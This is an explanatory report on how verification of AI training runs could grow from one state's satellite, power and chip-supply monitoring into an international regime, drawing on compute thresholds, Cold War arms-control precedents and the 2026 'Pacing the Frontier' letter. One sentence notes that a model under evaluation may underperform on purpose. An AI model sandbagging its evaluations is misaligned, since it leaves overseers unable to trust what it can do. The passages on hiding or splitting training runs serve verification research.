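# How AI verification could grow from one country's monitoring into an international regime

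## What AI verification checks, and why it may have to start small

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is following a rule or whether its claims are true. Arms control treaties depend on it. In AI, the parties are states and the companies that build the most capable models. The rules would cover things such as how large a model anyone may train and which safety tests must come first. Governments are unlikely to accept such rules if they cannot tell whether others follow them.

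For example, two rival states could agree to a modest rule that requires each to declare to the other every AI training run above a fixed size. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and a declaration is a party's own formal statement, which the other side can then check. Each state could still train whatever it likes, provided it declares the runs above that size.

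Monitoring, verification and enforcement are different jobs under this rule. Taking a satellite photograph of a new data centre on the rival's territory is monitoring, because it adds an observation, and it doesn't require the rival's consent. Verification starts when analysts compare the photograph with the rival's declarations and judge whether the building could have held an undeclared run. Enforcement is the response to a breach, from a diplomatic protest to a cut in chip supplies or the end of the agreement.

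*Verification for International AI Governance*, a survey by Harack, Trager and colleagues that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in 2025, separates unilateral techniques, such as satellite imagery and intelligence work, from cooperative ones. In cooperative verification, a "Prover" tries to show that it complies and a "Verifier" weighs the evidence. Each of the two rivals would take both roles. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists confidence-building as a purpose of verification, alongside detection and deterrence, because a state that complies may want a safe way to prove it.

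### Why chips and data centres are the usual object

The UN Scientific Advisory Board bases its case for checking computing power, or compute, on the fact that it is physical. Compute sits in buildings, while algorithms and data are easy to copy and can cross a border unnoticed. Large clusters of chips are easier to detect than code, and inspectors can count the chips and measure their speed. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, cannot do without compute, and the amount used to train them doubled about every six months over a decade. Governments can also withhold chips, which ties verification to enforcement and makes the chips themselves a source of conflict. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a scheme needs fewer firms to cooperate.

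The "fixed size" in the example is a training threshold, an amount of compute above which a run must be declared, monitored or forbidden. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give the two best-known thresholds. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the US AI Diffusion Framework, which the US government has since dropped, set its threshold at 10²⁶.

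A threshold can be converted into a number of chips, because the total operations in a training run equal the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. An Nvidia H100 sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, or about 3 × 10²¹ over 90 days. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days, and a run of 10²⁵ takes about 3,200. Counting a rival's chips therefore helps a country estimate the size of the runs the rival could be hiding.

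The two states would still have to agree on which compute to count. According to the research group Epoch AI, the standard method adds up the compute used in pre-training, when a model learns from a large amount of text, and in post-training, which refines the model. Much current work, such as generating synthetic data or distilling one model into another, falls partly outside that total. A state could therefore stay under the threshold by shifting compute to uncounted steps.

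A deeper problem is that the same amount of compute produces more capability every year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) called compute an imperfect proxy for risk that would become less reliable as algorithms improved, and Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules aimed at pre-training scale would miss gains from models that "reason" longer when in use. In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier. If the two rivals had set their threshold at 10²⁶, most of that year's Claude models would not have had to be declared.

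In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) read the disclosure as very bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, since unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Anthropic's larger Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and newer methods cut the requirement threefold, a model of that level would still take 10²⁶. Nesov's figures are guesses, but his reasoning holds. Better methods lower the minimum compute needed without removing it, though smaller sites, and more of them, would then need checking. Harack and colleagues had deliberately assumed both rapid algorithmic progress and training spread over many small data centres, and still judged verification workable after some years of preparation. The disclosure is therefore a stronger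 argument against a threshold of 10²⁶ than against checking compute at all.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose another answer: instead of declaring single runs, companies would regularly disclose how they divide all their compute, for instance between serving customers, safety work and research on new capabilities, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Under this rule, a company would gain nothing by splitting one large run into several small ones.

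### What the two rivals would have to check

Verifiers would begin with how many chips exist and who has them. They would have to look beyond the leading AI companies, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

The location of computing capacity also complicates verification. A developer can rent capacity in a third country, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out, and smugglers can divert chips before anyone installs them in a monitored building. An accurate inventory of the data centres on the rival's soil would not reveal a run the rival had placed abroad.

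Establishing what the chips compute is harder. From outside, a hall of 30,000 chips used to answer customers' questions looks much like one used to train a new model. Harack and colleagues conclude that unilateral methods can show the broad shape of a state's investment in chips and power but are of limited use for checking the computations themselves, so this check needs the host's cooperation and special techniques inside the data centre. Ruling out an undeclared run is also harder than confirming a declared one, because the verifier must account for every sufficiently large group of chips all the time instead of examining one event.

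The last thing to check is what the finished model can do. Two training runs of equal size can produce models with very different abilities, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers the tools for examining a model's inner workings inadequate for proving much to an outsider. Evaluators can test behaviour instead, although a model may underperform on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model gains from later training, when it learns by trial and reward to write code and solve scientific problems.

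The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a procedure close to the example. Under this procedure, a developer notifies its government or an international body before it trains a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the chips confirms the notification before it grants access. The procedure is less effective when a developer owns its data centres, because the same firm then files the notification and confirms it.

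### The deadlock

Neither the rule nor the checks can easily come first. If the two states sign a rule without checks, each must worry that the other is training in secret, and the safest response is to do the same. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties fail to cooperate, though both would gain from it, because neither can rely on the other. But a state has little reason to admit inspectors before there is a rule. They might learn the location and size of its clusters, and perhaps what its military does with them, while the state would get nothing in return. Specialists call this the transparency-security tradeoff.

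Technology may loosen the knot, though not at once. Experts disagree widely about chips that could report on their own use in a way that hostile states would trust. The estimates that the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected run from two years and tens of millions of dollars, up to production at scale, all the way to "total impossibility". Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements by whether states could verify them now or after five years of serious effort:

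| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
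| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The declaration rule falls under the regulation of data-centre computations, so the two rivals could not fully verify it today. They could verify it later only if somebody paid for the preparation before there was a treaty to justify the expense. Verification methods have preceded a treaty before. Harack and colleagues recount that, late in the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic deals and eventually made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

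This is why small first steps have attracted interest. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects an incremental approach to start with self-reporting and with records that cryptography makes hard to falsify, but it says self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight. A first exchange of unverified declarations between the two rivals would prove little about compliance, but each side could compare the other's statement with what it can already see.

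### Three directions of growth

A regime that starts small can grow by adding parties, giving verifiers deeper access, or adopting stricter rules. The number of parties can grow from one state acting alone (unilateral) to two parties (bilateral) or a small chosen group (minilateral), and then to many parties under common rules (multilateral). Each of the three kinds of growth can happen without the others, though people often picture them as a single sequence.

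With the published loss curves, verification grew only by adding a company. OpenAI released its record in November 2026, and Anthropic answered with its own in December. Neither had to admit the other's inspectors or accept a binding limit. Access can also deepen inside a single company, without a second company or a new law. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with staff-like access who would check the company's published figures.

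A regime can tighten its rules without adding members or expanding access. When Anthropic backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, it called a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the higher threshold alone can miss strong models, and expected the lower one to burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

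If the two rivals made the same change, they would need no new partner or inspection right, but they would have more to verify with their existing access, because a qualifying run would now fit into a cluster a tenth the size. Epoch AI notes that any fixed threshold comes to cover a large number of models unless regulators raise it over time. A rule that nobody amends can therefore come to cover more than its checks can handle. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028.

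### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Until 2026 this was mostly a subject for researchers. On 28 July of that year, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement. They asked only that the US government support international work on the technical and governance tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means controlling how fast AI capabilities advance, by slowing or pausing when needed. The signatories are particularly worried that AI could automate AI research, making capabilities advance faster than people can understand or control them.

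The statement asks for tools, not a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that it asks no company to slow down now, although the headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented it as a demand for slower development. The signatories want slowing down to be an option. They describe much the same deadlock, writing that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

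They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment work at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company helped word the letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

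Reports of the number of signatories differ because people kept signing. The launch-day list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous in the copy that akrolsmir (2026) saved that evening in *Pacing the Frontier*. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) gave 1,273 on 30 July, and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 on 2 August, the latest exact count. This is consistent with the "more than 1,300" that US congressman Josh Gottheimer cited two days later in a statement of support, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*.

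Critics responded at once. The Next Web quoted the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who said the companies "could just stop", and the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Others suspected established firms of trying to keep newcomers out. Verification could help to answer Catalini's question. Restraint by American companies alone gives nobody any evidence about what Chinese companies are doing. A rule that both sides can check at least makes waiting a reasonable choice for each.

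Some of those involved soon wanted more than tools. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities. The same month, US state legislators published a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) urging the frontier companies to immediately negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could independently verify.

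## Why a small first step can make a larger one possible

Each of the two rivals would declare its large training runs if it could count on the other to do the same. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear weapons, and during the Cold War a few social scientists began to work out a solution. One side takes a step so small that a betrayal would do little harm, then decides the size of its next step based on how the other side responds.

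### A step that invites an answer

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, set out the best-known version of this idea in a 1962 book and called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. He drew it from the arms race. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), in The Harvard Crimson, reports his talk to a Harvard disarmament group, in which he argued that the great powers were already geared to respond to each other's military moves. A move that lowered tension might draw a response too.

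Under GRIT, a state announces a small concession in advance, carries it out on schedule and invites its rival to respond in any form. *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) restates the scheme as ten rules, four of which protect the state that moves first. That state must keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate and enough conventional forces to meet a conventional attack. It should spread its concessions over several regions and kinds of activity, and take bigger risks only after the rival has reciprocated. If the rival does nothing, the concessions stay about the same size, and Osgood wanted them to continue for a considerable time. He admitted that this "raises the hackles of most military men".

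The tenth rule is that steps should be "as susceptible to verification as possible". Osgood expected that early steps with an obvious meaning would gradually reduce suspicion and, with it, resistance to formal verification. If he was right, a voluntary declaration now could make an inspection easier for the two AI rivals to accept later.

Osgood's main example began on 10 June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States was stopping nuclear tests in the atmosphere and would not resume them unless another country did. Five days later the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the move and announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers. More exchanges followed until November. Osgood judged the two sides' concessions roughly proportional, though he was assessing a trial of his own theory. The American pledge was easier for outsiders to check than the Soviet one,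 because atmospheric tests spread fallout that other countries can detect, while bombers are built inside factories.

### How small the first step should be

Under GRIT, a government begins small, but GRIT includes no method for working out how small. Watson (1999) modelled this problem as a game in *Starting small and renegotiation*. Two partners who do not know whether they can rely on each other jointly choose how much is at stake at each point in the relationship. Each then decides alone whether to cooperate or betray the other. Watson showed that only one equilibrium passes a strong test of renegotiation, and in that equilibrium the stakes start low. Passing the test means, roughly, that the partners would not want to change the schedule of stakes as they learn about each other.

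A simple two-stage example, invented here as an illustration, shows why low stakes help. A state believes that its rival is trustworthy with probability q. If both cooperate at full scale, the state gains b. If the state cooperates and the rival cheats, the state loses c. The first step is a fraction s of full cooperation, and it brings that fraction of the gain or loss. Suppose for now that a cheat always cheats at the first opportunity. The state then breaks off after the first step if the rival has cheated, and otherwise goes on to full cooperation, whose value it multiplies by d because the benefit comes later. Starting is worthwhile when

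s[qb − (1 − q)c] + dqb ≥ 0

The first term is the expected result of the first step. The second is the chance that the partner has shown itself trustworthy by then, multiplied by the value of full cooperation with it.

Suppose a state thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its rival is honest (q). Full cooperation gains it 1 if the rival is honest (b) and loses it 2 if the rival cheats (c), and it values later gains at 0.9 of present ones (d). Full cooperation at once then has an expected value of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 2, or −1.1, which the expected later gain of 0.27 does not offset. A first step that is a fraction s of the full size reduces the expected loss to 1.1s without reducing the later gain, so it is worth taking if s is no more than 0.27 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.245. This state should therefore refuse full cooperation at once but accept a first step of up to about a quarter of the full size.

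The same formula gives these limits for other levels of trust:

| Probability that the rival is trustworthy | Largest first step worth taking, as a share of full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 |

Above a probability of about 0.51, the state can start at full size. At very low probabilities, the limit on the first step is very small but still above zero. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* finds something similar in a much more general model, where "good" partners can cooperate however pessimistic they initially are about each other. The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as negotiations and staff, which a step worth 2% of full cooperation might not cover.

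### The cheat that waits

The example is weak because it assumes that a cheat reveals itself at once. A patient cheat would behave well while little was at stake and betray its partner later, when it had more to gain. If every cheat did this, good behaviour at the first step would tell the state nothing about whether its rival was honest. The chance of facing an honest rival would still be only 0.3, and full cooperation at the second stage would have an expected value of 0.9 × −1.1, or −0.99. That loss is about four times what the state could have gained from a first step of 0.245.

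The first step can still make full cooperation possible if some cheats imitate honest partners. With these numbers, full cooperation at the second stage is worthwhile once the state thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to be honest. If the state starts with a probability of 0.3, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) raises it to two-thirds only if no more than about one cheat in five imitates an honest partner at the first step.

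A step is informative, then, only if a would-be cheat would give something up by taking it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, built a theory of reassurance between states on such costly signals. Kydd found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain where this difference in willingness comes from. Both kinds of state lose equally if they cooperate and are exploited, but a hostile state that cooperates also gives up a chance to exploit its partner, which a benign state never wanted.

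A first step can therefore be too small as well as too large. In the illustration, suppose a cheat gains 1 by cheating an honest partner at full scale, but only 0.5 when both cooperate. Like the honest state, it thinks its partner is honest with probability 0.3 and loses 2 if it cooperates while the partner cheats. Behaving well at the first step and cheating at the second is then worth 0.27 − 1.25s, while cheating straight away is worth 0.3s. If s is above about 0.174, the cheat does better by cheating straight away, which reveals it. If s is smaller, it waits until the second step. Steps between 0.174 and 0.245 are therefore large enough to tempt a cheat and small enough for an honest state to risk.

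That range can disappear. If the cheat expected to gain 3 instead of 1 from cheating at the second stage, it would wait at any first step below about 0.52, which is more than twice the largest first step an honest state could accept. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) reports experiments in which players divided the stakes of a prisoner's dilemma between two rounds, and likewise argues that the second round should be larger than the first but not too much larger. This is a serious problem for AI, because a state that could win a lasting advantage by secretly training a far more capable system would have reason to behave well through a long series of small steps before cheating.

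Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. They paired the players at random and gave each one the payoffs of either a benign or a hostile state. Players knew their own type and the chance that the other player was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. In each of two rounds, players chose whether to cooperate. The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to double them. Between rounds, players could earn 50 cents by correctly guessing the other player's type.

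The results went in the direction Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperation was weak evidence of good intentions. At the highest stakes they made nearly 85%, but they were much less willing to risk cooperating. Two benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

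However, the effect was much smaller than the theory implies. Kydd had argued that states with benign intentions can always find steps that reassure each other, however little they trust each other at first. When players started with only a one-in-three chance that the other was benign, between 60% and 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes and even though Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. Students playing for a dollar are very different from governments, but the result gives no reason to think that the two rivals could easily overcome the deep mistrust they start with.

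Haynes and Yoder (2024), in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, show that when a state reliably rewards cooperation, even a hostile rival has a strong incentive to cooperate for now, so the rival's cooperation reveals less about its intentions. A less responsive state learns more but gets less cooperation in the meantime. The paper illustrates this tradeoff with British policy before the First World War and applies it to relations between the United States and China. The tradeoff complicates Osgood's advice to enlarge each step as the rival reciprocates. Still, a government may reasonably prefer the short-term cooperation if it mainly wants its rival to declare this year's training runs, since the rival's motive for declaring them then matters less.

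### What observers add to a promise

A promise is a poor signal of compliance because a cheating state can make it as easily as an honest one. Admitting observers is a better signal because a cheating state risks exposing its violation. That risk comes on top of one that honest states also face, which is that observers may learn secrets unrelated to the rule.

Observers also keep watching after the first step, which gives a cheat less reason to wait. Suppose a cheat expects to gain 3 at the second stage, as in one version of the illustration, and observers have some chance of discovering its preparations before it can act. If they do, the honest state breaks off. Once the chance of discovery is above about 53%, a first step of 0.245 again leads the cheat to reveal itself, even though observers could still miss its preparations almost half the time.

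A host that is cheating can easily let observers tour one data centre it has picked, because the undeclared training run can take place somewhere else. To be informative, access has to include places a cheating host would actually use, or at least places the host did not choose.

Documents that the National Security Archive (2019) published show that negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty discussed inspections even more intrusive than those in the final treaty, and that most of these proposals came from the Soviet side. A government that meant to keep banned missiles would have had little reason to want such inspections. But a government can also propose inspections because it expects the other side to refuse, and it then risks nothing, so letting inspectors in is better evidence of its intentions than proposing inspections.

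### The nuclear pledges of 1991 and 1992

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives are the largest trial of reciprocal steps without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield. There were about 1,700 in Europe and 400 in the United States, according to Koch (2018), *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*. Bush also ordered nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines and took strategic bombers off alert. He called on the Soviet Union to take similar steps, but did not make the American ones depend on its answer.

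The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, answered eight days later, on 5 October. An American delegation landed in Moscow that day to argue for a positive response and found that he was going to give one that evening. Gorbachev promised to eliminate all nuclear artillery, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to take tactical nuclear weapons off ships and submarines. In some respects he went further than Bush, announcing a one-year halt to nuclear testing and promising to cut strategic warheads to 5,000, 1,000 below the limit in the START treaty. In a second exchange, Bush announced more cuts on 28 January 1992, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, replied in detail the next day. Between December 1990 and December 1994, the American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979.

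It is hard to say how much of this was reassurance, because several of the concessions gave up little. The Soviet Union had never routinely kept its bombers on alert, so taking them off alert changed almost nothing, and it had already planned to retire the submarines that Gorbachev offered to withdraw. Bush cancelled three missile programmes that the Senate had just voted not to fund. Both governments also had other urgent reasons to act. A coup against Gorbachev had failed that August, American officials feared for the security of Soviet warheads, and the Soviet Union was breaking up. The episode is good evidence that governments that already want to cut can move very fast without a treaty, but it is weaker evidence about rivals that both want to race ahead. Koch considers a repetition very unlikely.

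Neither side could verify what the other had done, and the pledges were vague. Gorbachev promised to eliminate "a portion" of the warheads for air defence, which Yeltsin later specified as half. Many American observers thought that moving naval warheads to "central storage" meant moving them far from operational bases, but Koch concludes that it probably meant only that a different department of the defence ministry took charge of them. At first the two governments exchanged detailed reports on their progress, but the Russian reports became less and less informative until the exchange stopped. In 2018 Russia's foreign ministry said that the country had eliminated three-quarters of its tactical weapons, but the initiatives provided no way to prove or disprove this.

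The uncertainty has lasted more than thirty years. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) cited a Federation of American Scientists estimate of 1,477 Russian warheads for these shorter-range forces. A month later, in the federation's *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) put the figure at about 1,794 and said they did not have high confidence in it. They raised the estimate mainly because the US military had published its own total for the Russian arsenal, which included "up to 2,000" warheads of this kind.

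For long-range warheads, by contrast, the federation's estimate closely matched the American military's figure. Russia had regularly supplied data on those forces under the New START treaty until it suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty does not explain the whole difference, because nearly all of Russia's shorter-range launchers can also fire conventional weapons, and a satellite photograph does not show whether a launcher has nuclear or conventional ones. But Kristensen and colleagues call the treaty critical to their work and expect confidence in their figures to fall now that it has expired.

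The lack of verification also weakened political support for such pledges. When the US Senate approved New START in 2010, it required the president to seek verifiable cuts in tactical nuclear weapons. Koch infers from this that senators would have opposed another round of parallel pledges. The United States now has about 100 tactical nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*, and Russia has rejected American attempts to negotiate limits on its much larger stock.

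All the officials Koch interviewed nevertheless considered the initiatives a success. The United States had been ready to make its cuts anyway, so even a partial Soviet response was better than nothing. That judgement seems fair for the cuts themselves, but the initiatives worked less well as a basis for later agreements because the two governments had never settled what each could look at on the other's territory.

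### Slowing down and opening up

In 1991 the United States gave up weapons that many of its commanders no longer needed and kept a strategic arsenal that could still deter an attack. A government that slowed its AI development would have no obvious equivalent to fall back on. Its rival could use the time to overtake it, and the lead might be very hard to regain if AI speeds up AI research. Catalini made this point by asking why China would wait. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that researchers see the same competitive pressure as a reason to prefer international agreements to national rules, because states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety.

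In the illustration, if the state would lose 10 instead of 2 when a rival cheats, and everything else stays the same, the largest worthwhile first step falls from 0.245 to about 0.04. A government that expects to lose a decisive race may reasonably conclude that any slowdown large enough to be useful is unsafe.

This argument is strong against unilateral restraint, where a state stops doing something that its rival may go on doing, but much weaker against unilateral transparency, where a state lets others see what it is doing and carries on at the same speed. The first state could publish a list of its large training runs without training fewer models. It could also admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to do. If the other side gave nothing in return, the first state would have lost some secrets but would not have fallen behind. If that halved the loss from a cheating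 rival, from 2 to 1, the largest worthwhile first step would rise to about 0.675, provided that openness is worth as much to the state as restraint would have been.

Transparency alone may well be worth less than a limit on AI development, because it slows nobody down. If a state discloses a rapid build-up of chips, its rival may build faster, either out of alarm or because it learns that it is behind. A state that later stops publishing cannot take back what it has already disclosed.

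A government can also combine the two. It can open some of its own work to outsiders immediately, and offer to slow down only if its rival also slows down and lets others check that it has.

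## What one government can check without the other's consent

Each of the two rivals can learn a good deal about the other on its own, before either opens a laboratory or offers to slow down. It would use national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools for checking other states from outside. The first few nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had no other form of verification, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Analysts could count several types of missile in satellite photographs and use radar to detect banned missile tests.

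A large AI data centre is also easy to spot. But the rule the two rivals have in mind covers training runs, which happen inside the building and don't have to take place in a large one.

### What satellites show

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the heat has to leave the building. Analysts therefore look at a building's cooling equipment to estimate how much computing it holds. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied this method to a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips.

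They bought high-resolution commercial images and used the type, size and number of the cooling units to estimate how much heat they could remove. They found far fewer cooling towers on otherwise near-identical buildings in the northern part of the campus, and judged that those buildings probably held no powerful AI chips. Four other finished buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment. Details in the images suggested that three of the four were running. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another, coloured ghosting around the fans showed that the blades were turning.

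Because a photograph of a roof can't show which chips are underneath, Cottier and Bye estimated them from figures for Huawei's chip sales, assuming that four months pass between a chip's sale and its use. They concluded that the campus was running about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the combined performance of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each H100, a campus of that size could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days, or anywhere from 21 to 80 days across the interval. A foreign government would learn that the site is big enough for such a run but not what the chips were doing, and Huawei's documents describe the servers as designed both for training models and for running them.

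Cottier and Bye knew where to look, but finding an unannounced site is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tried to establish the size below which the search fails. It relies mainly on a program for detecting data centres in satellite images, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program found every facility in its sample above 10 MW, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones.

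Cooling also explains this result. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their 10 MW limit comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

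These figures assume nobody is trying to hide the site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but only under demanding conditions, and that satellites would probably reveal the construction. Mines and excavated caverns would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, because trucks and staff attract no attention there. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be hard to hide.

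Infrared images, which record heat, could help. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect them to work best alongside inspections of suspect sites. But an inspection needs the host's consent, so a government acting alone could not use one to confirm its suspicions.

Even a modest agreement would make these methods more useful. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) notes that the two rivals could promise to exchange data and not to interfere with each other's observations, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the START treaty. Hiding a data centre from satellites could then breach the agreement, however its chips were used.

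### Power and the length of a training run

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 MW, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that 5,000 H100s use about 6 MW in all, as much as some 5,500 American homes. At that rate, 10,000 would use about 12 MW.

A data centre uses nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A government with access to electricity records could search for that pattern, but it would also find cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000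 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, enough to power about 100 H100s.

The records also belong to the rival's own electricity companies, so a foreign government would need their cooperation or a spy to get them. A determined state could also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart give the example of the US navy, which has at least a hundred reactors, each producing from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds.

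The same 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second between them. They finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days, and a run of 10²⁶ in about 290 days. The times for other sites follow in the same way:

| H100s at the site | Power of the chips alone | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | What an observer would notice if nobody hid the site |
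|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a container |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | Unusually large cooling plant for the building |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | A very large data centre |

Satellites are good at finding large data centres because the buildings take a long time to construct and stay in one place. A training run leaves no comparable trace. A site with 10,000 chips could complete an undeclared run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, and photographs taken before, during and after the run would look the same. Power use might in principle differ between training and other work, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would reveal training by a state that was trying to disguise it.

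A state could also divide one run among several sites. In distributed training, distant data centres work on the same model and exchange results over a network. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. Each site would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, which is below the size that satellites reliably find. If the division made training 30% slower, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 38 days instead of 29. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to be able to tolerate this slowdown, although when they wrote, nobody had demonstrated such dispersed training at full scale.

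### Chip records, smugglers and informants

For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding the buildings that house them. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips that matter. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

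Sales records already show which companies own most of the world's frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to their owners. Far fewer have been located. The data centres that Epoch AI had identified, in a search limited to large sites, held only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total.

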